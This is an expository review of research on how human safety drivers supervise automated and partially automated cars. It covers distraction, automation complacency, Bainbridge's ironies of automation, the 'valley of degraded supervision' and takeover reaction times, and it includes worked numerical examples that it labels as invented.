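In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied 29 drivers of a Volvo whose Pilot Assist system steers within the lane and controls speed. The researchers measured how much time the drivers spent on activities that occupied their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. They split the drivers into three groups because Volvo's dealer updated the software twice between 2016 and 2019. The table covers highway driving above 25 mph.

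| Group and period | Distracted when driving manually | Distracted with Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

At first, Groups A and B were less distracted with the automation than without it, but later they were more distracted. *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, a study of five Level 2 cars on highways in Salt Lake City, also found that new users initially paid more attention to their surroundings with the automation on than when driving themselves. People seem to watch an unfamiliar system carefully, but they may not keep doing so.

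The Volvo figures are less reliable than they look. Group B's 24.7 percent comes from about 36 minutes of driving, and group A's increase was not statistically significant. Group C provides far more data, but its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They had the latest software, and the researchers had also recruited them under different rules and given them training that emphasised the system's benefits, so it is unclear which difference mattered. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a press summary, states that all three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but for groups A and B that was true only in the second half of the month.

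The change in these drivers from one fortnight to the next looks more like automation complacency than a vigilance decrement. The average trip included only 13 minutes of highway driving, so few people drove for as long as Mackworth's subjects kept watch.

The other study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. They covered 12,161 miles with its Autopilot system on and triggered 3,858 reminders to pay attention, which the car gave when it did not detect slight turns of the steering wheel. By the fourth week, drivers were getting 26 percent more first-stage reminders per 1,000 miles than in the first, but 64 percent fewer that escalated to louder warnings, because they had learned how long they could wait before responding.

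The reminders were a poor measure of attention. In about half of the first-stage cases, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. The reminder also drew drivers' eyes to the central screen, so the share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 77 percent before the reminder to 56 percent during it. Mueller and colleagues therefore coded the video directly. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers spent on other activities rose by 9 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, as did the share they spent looking down or over their shoulders. The researchers examined only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after them, so these figures do not describe whole trips.

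In 16 cases, a driver ignored the warnings for so long that the car slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One driver accounted for 12 of them. A driver like that can go unnoticed in an average, and a company that employs hundreds of operators should expect to hire a few such people.

Reagan and colleagues cite NTSB crash reports from 2017 and 2020 as evidence that driver inattention played a major role in several deaths in cars with partial automation.

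### Customers and paid operators

Test drivers differ from the people in these studies in some ways that should help them keep watching and in others that should make it harder. They have more training, a supervisor and a job to lose, all of which should help.

But the Volvo and Tesla drivers could switch the automation off whenever they liked, and the Volvo drivers drove manually more than 60% of the time. A test driver may have to supervise the system for hours on a route they have already driven dozens of times. Vasquez, who was paid to watch, looked down for about the same share of the time as group C spent on distracting activities with Pilot Assist. The two measures differ, and she is only one operator, but her case shows that pay and a rule against phones do not guarantee better attention than a customer's.

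## Why a more reliable system can be harder to supervise

Developers expect their software to improve during testing, and each improvement gives the operator less to do. A test driver who took over several times an hour in spring may take over once a week by autumn. The car is now less dangerous per mile, but the driver has had months of evidence that nothing happens when they look away. The test is safer overall only if the car's improvement outweighs any loss of attention by the driver.

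### Complacency, fatigue and justified trust

Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little, usually because it rarely fails. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) quote NASA's coding manual for aviation incidents, which defines complacency as resting on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state."

Fatigue differs from complacency because it reduces the attention an operator can give to anything, and sleep or a break helps. A complacent operator may be wide awake and doing something else well, and a break doesn't change their beliefs about the car.

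Complacency is hard to distinguish from justified trust. Hardly anyone watches a lift for signs of failure, and few would call that complacent. Trust is justified when the amount of checking suits how often the system fails and how much harm a missed failure would do. Calling an operator complacent therefore requires a standard for how much checking is enough, and researchers have disagreed about what that standard should be.

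### Constant and changing reliability

The best-known experiment on complacency used a flight simulation on a personal computer. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with a total of 40 people. The 1992 report describes a test with 24 people.

Each person had three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre, and they pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady. An automated routine handled the third task, watching four gauges for temperature and pressure. Sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, a pointer moved away from its normal position. When the routine detected this, a red light came on and the routine corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed the fault (a silent failure), a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had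 ten seconds to notice and press a key. The researchers told people that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but also told them to focus on the other two tasks.

For half of the people, the routine's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of every 16 faults (87.5 percent) for some of them and 9 of every 16 (56.25 percent) for the rest. For the other half, its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

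The people whose routine changed in reliability soon caught more than 80 percent of the faults it missed. Those whose routine had constant reliability caught far fewer, and the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes. When the researchers shut the routine down for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up. Both groups did equally well at steering and managing fuel, so the better group did not gain its advantage by neglecting those tasks.

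The difference in monitoring came from whether the automation's reliability was constant, not from how high it was. Within the constant-reliability group, people whose routine caught 87.5 percent of faults did about as well as those whose routine caught 56.25 percent, so the result does not prove that people watch more reliable machines less. Even the better routine failed twice every ten minutes, far too often for a car. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also limit performance with automation that was at least 99 percent reliable, but they did not test this.

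Updates to a learning system may not change its performance sharply or often enough to keep its operators alert. In the experiment, performance alternated every ten minutes between two levels that were far apart, while a test driver may go weeks without noticing any difference.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that when people had only the gauges to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. This is encouraging for backup operators who only have to watch, but less so if the company adds a logging tablet, as Uber did, or the operator brings a phone.

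### When checking less makes sense

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers used the idea of complacency. They complained that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be "the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

A person with several tasks cannot look at everything at once. The best strategy is to divide glances among the displays according to how often each needs attention and how serious a miss would be. A display that rarely needs attention should get few glances, so even someone who follows the best schedule will miss some brief signals. To prove complacency, a researcher therefore has to show that the person looked less often than the best schedule required, not just that they missed a signal.

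*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a standard of this kind to published data from a flight simulation. In the model, the best monitoring schedule was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. People using automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored less efficiently than they could have, which fits complacency. But they became more efficient over time, and complacency should have made them less efficient.

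The objection is weaker for a test driver, because a missed failure can kill someone. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a car averages 25 mph and needs an intervention once every 10,000 miles, or every 400 hours, and that each failure is visible for three seconds before it is too late to act. An operator who watches the road for three seconds has about a 1 in 480,000 chance of catching a failure. If one in a hundred missed failures kills someone, and a death counts as a loss of $10 million, those three seconds prevent about 20 cents of expected harm. The company pays an operator who earns $25 an hour about 2 cents for that time. Constant watching is therefore worth about ten times what it costs, and it would remain worthwhile until failures became about ten times rarer.

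However, most of that benefit goes to other people on the road. The operator experiences hundreds of hours in which looking away has no consequence, and may reasonably conclude that doing so is safe. Moray and Inagaki's point about blame therefore still applies, because an employer who designs a job in which people reliably learn to stop checking should expect them to stop.

### Rare targets

People also miss rare things even when they are looking for them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool, much as an airport screener searches bags for a weapon. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. One cause was that people who seldom found anything gave up on each image sooner.

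A driver doesn't decide when to stop searching one scene and move to the next, so the effect may be larger or smaller on the road. But the experiment shows that a company can't assume an operator whose eyes are on the road will detect rare failures as well as common ones.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic explanation of why automation can make the operator's job harder is older than these experiments. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. The argument of Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, runs roughly as follows:

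1. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave the operators whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate.
2. The operators' remaining job is to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone who can, when it goes wrong.
3. People cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, and they check a system poorly after it has worked well for a long time. An alarm can watch for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
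4. People who are not controlling a process know less about its current state. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over at once must act on very little information.
5. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and it requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.
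6. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than a person. The operator therefore cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concludes that automation gives operators a task that only someone actively controlling the process can do. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

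Some of the premises apply better to test drivers than others. The half-hour limit is too strict for a varied road scene, although Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible. An attentive test driver can follow the traffic without steering, so the premise about missing information applies mostly to a driver who has looked away. In the Tempe crash, the operator looked up about one second before impact and had only that second to understand the scene.

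The premise that the computer is better than the person checking it did not fit Uber's car in 2018 well, because any competent driver who was watching could have seen that the car was about to hit a pedestrian. The premise will fit better when cars drive more skilfully than their operators, because an unusual manoeuvre might be either a mistake or a good response to something the operator hasn't seen.

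Researchers still use Bainbridge's argument. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies her idea of an irony, a solution that makes a problem larger, to the study of human factors itself.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to test whether people cope worse with failures when a machine does more of the work. Their scale ran from machines that only gather or analyse information to machines that also choose an action and carry it out. As the machine did more, people and machine together performed better in routine operation, and people's workload tended to fall. But people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The drawbacks seemed most likely to appear when the machine began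 to choose actions as well as analyse information.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that the pattern comes mainly from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and only one of those, a study of air traffic controllers, measured how well people resumed the automated task after a failure. It found no effect of the amount of automation. They also describe a study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator, where more automation improved the operators' understanding of the situation but did not change how well they performed their main task.

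The dispute continued in the journal *Human Factors*. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators doing realistic control tasks and did not find the predicted trade-offs. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation and its measures were not a proper test. Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

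The sceptics are right that a few hours in a laboratory do not make a student comparable to a licensed operator. The same caution applies to the complacency experiment, whose participants had ten minutes of practice. But a few null results from professionals are weak evidence that the effect disappears with expertise, especially since most of the earlier studies of professionals did not measure performance after a failure.

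The dispute also differs slightly from a test driver's problem. A self-driving car already chooses and carries out its actions, so it stays near the top of the scale throughout testing while its failures become rarer. Many studies of ordinary drivers don't isolate the effect of rarer failures either. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined studies of partial automation because earlier findings conflicted. Some studies, for example, had found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on. Comparing automated with manual driving shows whether automation affects attention, but researchers have to compare more and less reliable versions of the same system to learn whether more reliable automation affects it more.

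### The valley of degraded supervision

Koopman and Osyk's safety argument requires a failure profile that a human can supervise, so a lower failure rate is not automatically better. They describe five regions, from the least mature software to the most.

| How often the software fails | Effect on the operator | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Every few seconds, dangerously | Constantly busy | The software is not ready for public roads |
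| Moderately often, but works or is harmless most of the time | Likely to stay alert, since the next failure may be minutes away | Whether the operator responds well, and eventually tires |
| Infrequently | May lose focus and track of the situation | Failures are still common enough to be dangerous, and the operator often misses them |
| Very infrequently, and the system detects most failures itself | Relatively disengaged | Whether warnings come early enough |
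| Essentially never | Has almost nothing to do | Whether "never" is true |

The miss probability likely rises from each row to the next while the failure rate falls. Koopman and Osyk expect the middle row to be the most dangerous and call it the "valley of degraded supervision." In one of their two hypothetical curves, poor supervision makes the test car less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. In the other, better supervision prevents this.

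*Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a 2018 blog post, suggests a similar "valley of danger" and gives cruise control as an example of automation that falls safely outside it. A driver using ordinary cruise control has to adjust the speed every few miles, so they rarely fail to notice that traffic has slowed.

An invented example shows how the valley could arise:

| Software version | Needs intervention once every | Operator misses | One unhandled failure every |
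|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 miles |
| Improved | 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 500,000 miles |
| Mature | 1,000,000 miles | 1 in 2 | 2,000,000 miles |

Between the early and improved versions, the software comes to fail 100 times less often, but the operator becomes 200 times more likely to miss a failure, so harm doubles. With the mature version, the operator misses half of all failures, but the test is still safer than it was with the early version.

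The example depends heavily on how good the operator is at first. A miss probability can't exceed 1, so if failures become 100 times rarer, harm can increase only if the operator originally missed fewer than 1 in 100. Suppose the operator of the early version missed 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The early version would then have one unhandled failure every 100,000 miles, and the improved version would be five times safer, even though its operator still misses 1 in 50.

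Wolfe's experiment illustrates the same limit. People missed about four times the share of tools when tools were 50 times rarer, but the number they missed per 100 images still fell from 3.5 to 0.3 because there were far fewer to find. In a road test, operator performance would have to decline much more steeply for greater reliability to increase the number of missed failures. That is possible for obvious failures, which an alert driver almost never misses and an inattentive one may miss often. It is less likely for failures that even alert drivers frequently miss, because their performance has less room to get worse.

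The evidence supports the claim that operators may miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, but the idea that this increases harm is still a hypothesis. That possibility is a good reason not to relax supervision just because the software has improved. Uber's trainer said that solo operators typically tested the more mature software, so the company may have removed the second person just when the remaining one was becoming more likely to stop watching.

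### How to tell whether a programme is in the valley

To find out whether a more reliable version of its software is less safe under human supervision, a company would need to know how often each version needs an intervention on the same roads and what share of those failures its operators miss. Multiplying the two gives the rate of missed failures. If that rate rises from the older version to the more reliable one, the decline in supervision has outweighed the improvement in the software.

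Ordinary test driving produces this information too slowly. With the improved software in the example, operators would miss ten failures in about 5 million miles. With the early version, they would miss ten in 10 million miles, roughly the distance that all the companies with California permits together drive in a year.

A clean crash record is not conclusive either. If harm occurred on average once every 500,000 miles, a company would have about a 5 percent chance of driving 1.5 million miles without any harm.

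Companies can quickly count interventions, but the count can be badly misleading. In the example, interventions fall from 100 per 10,000 miles to about one, which looks like enormous progress even though harm has doubled. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that companies can use the trend in disengagements to plan testing but should not base safety decisions directly on it.

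An average failure rate can also differ from what a particular operator experiences. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* repeats a report that Uber's cars needed help about once every 13 miles. On Koopman and Osyk's account, that should have been often enough to keep operators alert, yet Rafaela Vasquez spent about a third of the trip looking down. This may count against their account. But most interventions may have been for minor problems such as awkward lane changes, so an operator could take over every day without ever seeing the car fail to brake for a pedestrian. The car may also have performed better than average on that familiar route.

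A company could learn more by staging failures on a closed track or in a simulator, because it would know how many failures there were and how many the operators missed. But the staged failures would have to be rare and unexpected, or the operators would be more alert than they are on the road. If 200 operators each faced one staged failure during an otherwise ordinary shift, the company could easily tell a miss probability of 1 in 5 from 1 in 50. It could not reliably tell 1 in 50 from 1 in 100, because it would expect four misses in the first case and two in the second.

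## How fast people take over when warned

An operator who has stopped watching the road can still prevent a crash if the car sounds an alert early enough. The third condition, that the operator has enough time to act, is easiest to meet when there is an alert, because after a silent failure the operator first has to notice that something is wrong. Takeover times after an alert are therefore close to the best a company can expect.

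Much of the research concerns Level 3 drivers, who do not have to watch the road. Test drivers have to watch it, so they should respond faster, but a test driver who is looking at a phone is in much the same position as a Level 3 driver.

### From the alert to control

Suppose a driver is reading a message on a phone when the car sounds a chime. Several things have to happen before the driver is back in control:

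1. The driver hears the chime and recognises it as a takeover request.
2. The driver looks up at the road.
3. The driver puts the phone down and moves both hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals.
4. The driver works out where the car is, what is around it and what the danger is.
5. The driver chooses what to do, such as braking or changing lane.
6. The driver acts, then keeps correcting until the car is stable.

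These steps overlap, since the hands can move while the eyes are still searching the road. Takeover time covers only part of the sequence, from the alert, or the critical event if there is no alert, to the first control action. Many researchers count an action once the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10 percent of the way down. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, treat this as the first sign of conscious control. They note that the time people need just to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations.

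However, a driver can turn the wheel by 2 degrees without understanding the scene. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, put 40 people in a simulated self-driving car that handed back control at 55 or 65 mph. They had to take over and stay in their lane. The car left the lane in 69 percent of cases, yet all but one participant described their takeover as successful. The car's largest drift from the centre of the lane averaged 3 feet at 55 mph and 6.5 feet at 65 mph.

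Most participants (78 percent) began by steering and accelerating instead of braking, and about a third of those later remembered having braked. The sample was small, and the researchers call their results preliminary. A driver could have a short takeover time and still drift out of the lane, so takeover time is at most a lower bound on how long it takes to regain control.

### What changes the average

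*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 average takeover times, each for one group of people under one set of conditions. In every study, people had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals while the car drove.

The mean of these 520 averages was 2.72 seconds, in which time a car at 45 mph covers 55 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest comes from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so drivers had little reason to hurry.

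Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of changing one thing. They looked for correlations across all the studies, which uses more data but can mislead because the studies differ in many respects. They also fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of comparison. Urgency and handheld devices were important in all three analyses. The table gives results from the comparisons within studies.

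| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed before the alert | 1.19 s slower* |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 s slower* |
| Visual task with nothing in the hands | 0.29 s slower |
| Driver can anticipate the alert | 0.54 s faster* |
| Alert instead of no alert | 0.58 s faster |
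| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 s faster* |

\* Five or fewer studies.

People take far longer to take over when they are holding a device than when they are looking at a fixed screen. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people needed longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to perceive and process the alert. A visual alert alone works badly because people miss it. In the experiment by Favaro and colleagues, the car gave both a sound and an icon on its central screen, and half of the participants reported not seeing the icon.

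The benefit of experience supports training operators to some extent. But people in these experiments usually took over for the second time in the same session, or repeated the same scenario in another one. Some of the benefit probably comes from expecting another alert, and an operator who has not had one for weeks would lose that part.

In the statistical model, each condition in the table multiplies the takeover time by some factor, so the effects do not simply add up. Zhang and colleagues' coefficients give an expected average of about 1.8 seconds for a Level 2 driver who has no other task, hears an alert, faces an immediate risk of collision and has to take other traffic into account. If the same driver is looking at a phone in their hand, the average is about 2.4 seconds. At 45 mph, the car travels another 14 metres in the extra time before the driver responds.

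Age made no clear difference to how quickly drivers took over, even between groups with average ages of 26 and 71. One possible reason is that older drivers react more slowly but are more cautious, so they take over promptly even when they don't have to.

### Where a newer review disagrees

Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis of the National Technical University of Athens combined 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 cars in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time*. They found that people take over sooner with an alert and later when they have more time to respond. They estimate that each extra second available lengthens the takeover time by only 1.8 percent, so ten extra seconds would add about half a second to a typical takeover.

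The two meta-analyses conflict on the effect of traffic. Zhang and colleagues found slower takeovers when other vehicles were around, while Sekadakis and Yannis found takeovers about 11 percent faster with each step up in traffic volume and suggest that busy roads keep drivers attentive. Both effects may exist, since heavy traffic could keep drivers alert but also give them more to check before acting. An experiment by Körber and colleagues supports the finding that traffic slows takeovers: young drivers with no other task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. An experiment that varies traffic directly is better evidence of cause than a regression across studies with different designs. A single experiment doesn't settle the matter, but a company should not assume that busy streets will keep its operators quick.

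Findings on urgency appear to conflict. Sekadakis and Yannis associate urgent takeover requests with takeover times about 37 percent longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that people respond sooner when the situation is urgent. The conflict may be partly due to different definitions of urgency. Zhang and colleagues mostly classified urgency by how soon a collision would follow, but an alert can sound urgent when no collision is near.

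### Why a slower takeover can be a better one

People with more time take longer partly because they don't need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues draw on a distinction, from research on ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they are motivated to. Given ten seconds instead of three, a driver may check the mirrors and sit up properly before touching the wheel, rather than grabbing it immediately.

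In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given 5 seconds to take over did so after 2.10 seconds on average, and drivers given 7 seconds did so after 2.89 seconds. The second group was slower but still had more time left when they acted, 4.1 seconds compared with 2.9. Giving drivers more time does not always slow them down. When Huang and Pitts compared limits of 4 and 7 seconds, average takeover times were almost the same, at 1.75 and 1.79 seconds.

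Extra warning time often improves how drivers take over. Karimi, in the journal *Accident Analysis and Prevention*, reports that research has mostly found that drivers with little time take over faster but worse. Sekadakis and Yannis also found that shorter takeover times went with harder acceleration and braking, more weaving within the lane and moderately more crashes. The quick responses may not be the cause, because they happen mostly in emergencies, which would produce harder braking and more crashes anyway.

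In their review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues hypothesize that takeover quality rises with the time budget, peaks, and then declines moderately. A driver who is alerted long before anything happens may take the alert for a false alarm and ignore it. They have not yet put numbers on the curve.

Researchers recommend giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds to take over after a warning. Their recommendations vary because they test different situations and disagree about what counts as a good takeover. In the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, the recommended time was about 6 seconds longer than the average takeover time. According to Liang, Calvert and colleagues, drivers usually get 7 seconds in experiments, while Mercedes-Benz gives its customers 10 seconds on the road.

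To give a 7-second warning at 45 mph, a car has to detect the problem 141 metres ahead. It can often do that when approaching the edge of its service area, but not when its computer crashes or its software recognises a pedestrian late, as Uber's did in Tempe. A company can't choose to give a long warning of those failures.

### The slow tail

Crashes depend on the slowest responses, which an average can hide. Körber and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator 7 seconds to take over. In medium traffic, young drivers with no other task took 3.32 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. Those having a phone conversation took longer on average, 3.70 seconds, but their times varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.97 seconds.

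Takeover times usually have a skewed distribution. Nobody can respond in less than a fraction of a second, but a few people take several times as long as the average. A common way to represent this is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the takeover time follows a bell curve. If the takeover times have mean m and standard deviation s, the bell curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, where

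**σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2**

The share of people who take longer than t seconds is then

**1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)**

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For the drivers with no other task, σ is about 0.415 and μ about 1.114. With t = 7, the expression in brackets is (1.946 − 1.114)/0.415, or about 2.0, and about 2.3 percent of a bell curve lies above that point.

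| Time since the alert | Distance covered at 45 mph | Still to act, no other task | Still to act, phone conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 80 m | 26% | 33% |
| 5 s | 101 m | 12% | 10% |
| 7 s | 141 m | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 s | 201 m | 0.2% | 0.003% |

The drivers on the phone were slower on average, but on these assumptions the drivers with no other task were about five times as likely to need more than 7 seconds. The difference in spread could easily be chance, so this is no reason to let operators make phone calls. But it shows that comparing only averages can mislead us about which group is riskier.

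Among the drivers with no other task, the slowest 1 in 100 would need more than 8 seconds to take over. Their cars would travel at least 161 metres before they touched the controls, compared with 67 metres for a driver with the average takeover time.

The 2.3 percent is too low if the alert comes 7 seconds before a collision with something stationary, because the driver also needs time to stop the car. Stopping from 45 mph takes about 30 metres with firm braking at 0.7 g (0.7 times the acceleration of gravity), so the driver has to start braking within about 5.5 seconds of the alert. Nearly 8 percent of drivers would start too late to stop, although some of them could still steer around the obstacle.

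The calculation depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts only 0.5 percent of drivers above 7 seconds, less than a quarter of the log-normal figure. The experiment cannot show which curve is right above 7 seconds, because its drivers had only 7 seconds to take over. People who had 10 seconds would also behave differently, so the bottom row is the least reliable.

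Zhang and colleagues found that groups with longer average takeover times generally also had a larger spread (a correlation of 0.82), so a group's average is some guide to its slowest times. But they warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and that they cannot determine from their analysis what time budget is safe. A curve fitted to people who were awake and responded is no help in predicting cases where someone never responds.

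### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined took place in a real car. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* that simulators let researchers create situations too risky to test on a road. Researchers can also repeat exactly the same emergency with every participant.

People may react more slowly in these experiments because nobody gets hurt if they are late. Other features of the experiments probably make people faster. Martens and Zhang (2020) note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that participants know they are in an experiment. Most can guess that something will happen before it ends. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of them had practice. Studies also usually left people who never responded out of their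 average times, which makes those averages too short.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in takeover time between simple and sophisticated simulators, which is mildly reassuring. But even the best simulator cannot recreate a safety driver's fourth hour on a familiar route. The experiments are better evidence of which conditions slow people down than of how many seconds a particular operator will need.

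### Test drivers' reported times

Early versions of California's annual disengagement reports had to include how long companies' test drivers took to assume manual control on real roads, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019).

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first reports, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave usable times. After system failures, Google's drivers took over in an average of 0.83 seconds across 165 cases, and Mercedes-Benz's drivers in 0.84 seconds across 487. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, added another year of reports and more companies and found an average of 0.85 seconds. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi used data up to 2017 and found company averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.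 Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds from their analysis.

If these times are right, a typical test driver responds in well under half the 2.72 seconds of the experiments. Some of the difference is probably real. Test drivers are trained, expect failures, and often keep their hands near the wheel. Zhang and colleagues left out experiments in which people had to keep a hand on the wheel. If an alert had come at the start of the 2 to 4 seconds that the NTSB estimated for the Tempe crash, a driver who needed 0.85 seconds would have responded well within that period.

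But the companies measured their own drivers, and the state did not set a format for the data. Some companies reported only that a time was under one second. Volkswagen reported one of nearly four hours, which Banerjee and colleagues suspect is an error. Nobody outside the companies could check the more ordinary entries against video or vehicle logs.

The official definition was also narrow. Timing started when the car alerted the driver to a technology failure, so it left out the time a driver needed to notice a failure without an alert. It stopped when the driver "assumed manual control", which companies could interpret differently. One might record the moment the driver touched the brake, and another the moment the software registered the switch. Neither time would show whether the driver then steered safely.

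Most of the events were probably easy to handle. Of the 678 takeovers in Dixit and colleagues' breakdown by cause, 652 followed a system failure, such as a fault in hardware or software, and only 11 involved other road users. When a sensor fails on a clear street, the driver can take the wheel and keep driving. Banerjee and colleagues counted one accident for every 127 disengagements. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules says that the old reports included precautionary and routine interventions.

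Many of the events also happened often enough for drivers to expect them. Dixit and colleagues counted 980 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Mercedes-Benz, or about one every mile. Its drivers supplied three quarters of the reaction times after system failures. A driver who takes over every few minutes is in a very different position from an operator who has had nothing to do for a week.

The spread of takeover times matters as well as the average. Google and Mercedes-Benz reported almost the same average, but the standard deviation was 0.53 seconds at Google and 0.90 at Mercedes-Benz. If both sets of times were log-normal, drivers would have needed more than 3 seconds in about 0.6 percent of takeovers at Google and about 2.9 percent at Mercedes-Benz. The difference could reflect the drivers, the cars or the way each company recorded the times.

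The reports also offer a weak test of whether drivers react more slowly as the software improves. Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times rose with the total miles a company had driven, and attributed this to growing trust in the system. Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern in the longer data set. But the correlations that Dixit and colleagues report, 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz, account for less than 3 percent of the variation in reaction times. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi found no significant relationship for either company, but they appear to have used only 23 data points for Google's project, by then called Waymo, and 15 for Mercedes-Benz, so they could easily have missed correlations that weak.

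## Recognising an unannounced failure and acting correctly

Most of these takeover times are measured from an alert. A silent failure comes with no alert, so an operator who is watching the road still has to notice that the car is about to make a mistake, decide that it will not correct itself, and respond correctly. People can fail to do this even when they are looking directly at the hazard.

### Predicting the road and predicting the car

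Situation awareness, in the standard definition used by Wang, He and colleagues (2026) in *From Awareness to Intent*, means perceiving nearby things, understanding what they mean, and predicting what they will do next. A driver with good situation awareness sees a cyclist, notices that she is looking over her shoulder, and expects her to pull out. Someone who looks away or daydreams loses this awareness and may not have time to regain it after a sudden failure, according to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*.

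A mental model is a person's idea of how a system behaves, including what it can detect, when it brakes and how it tends to fail. In an ordinary car, a driver who expects a cyclist to pull out slows down. A backup operator also has to predict whether the car will slow down on its own, which takes a good mental model of the car.

DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 drivers to identify situations in which the automation would predictably fail. Before those failures, the drivers changed where they looked, and they took over sooner than when a failure was unpredictable. This supports briefing operators on a system's known weaknesses.

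### The waiting problem

A competent automated car may brake later than a human driver would and still stop in time, so an operator who waits to see whether it will brake uses up the time available to intervene.

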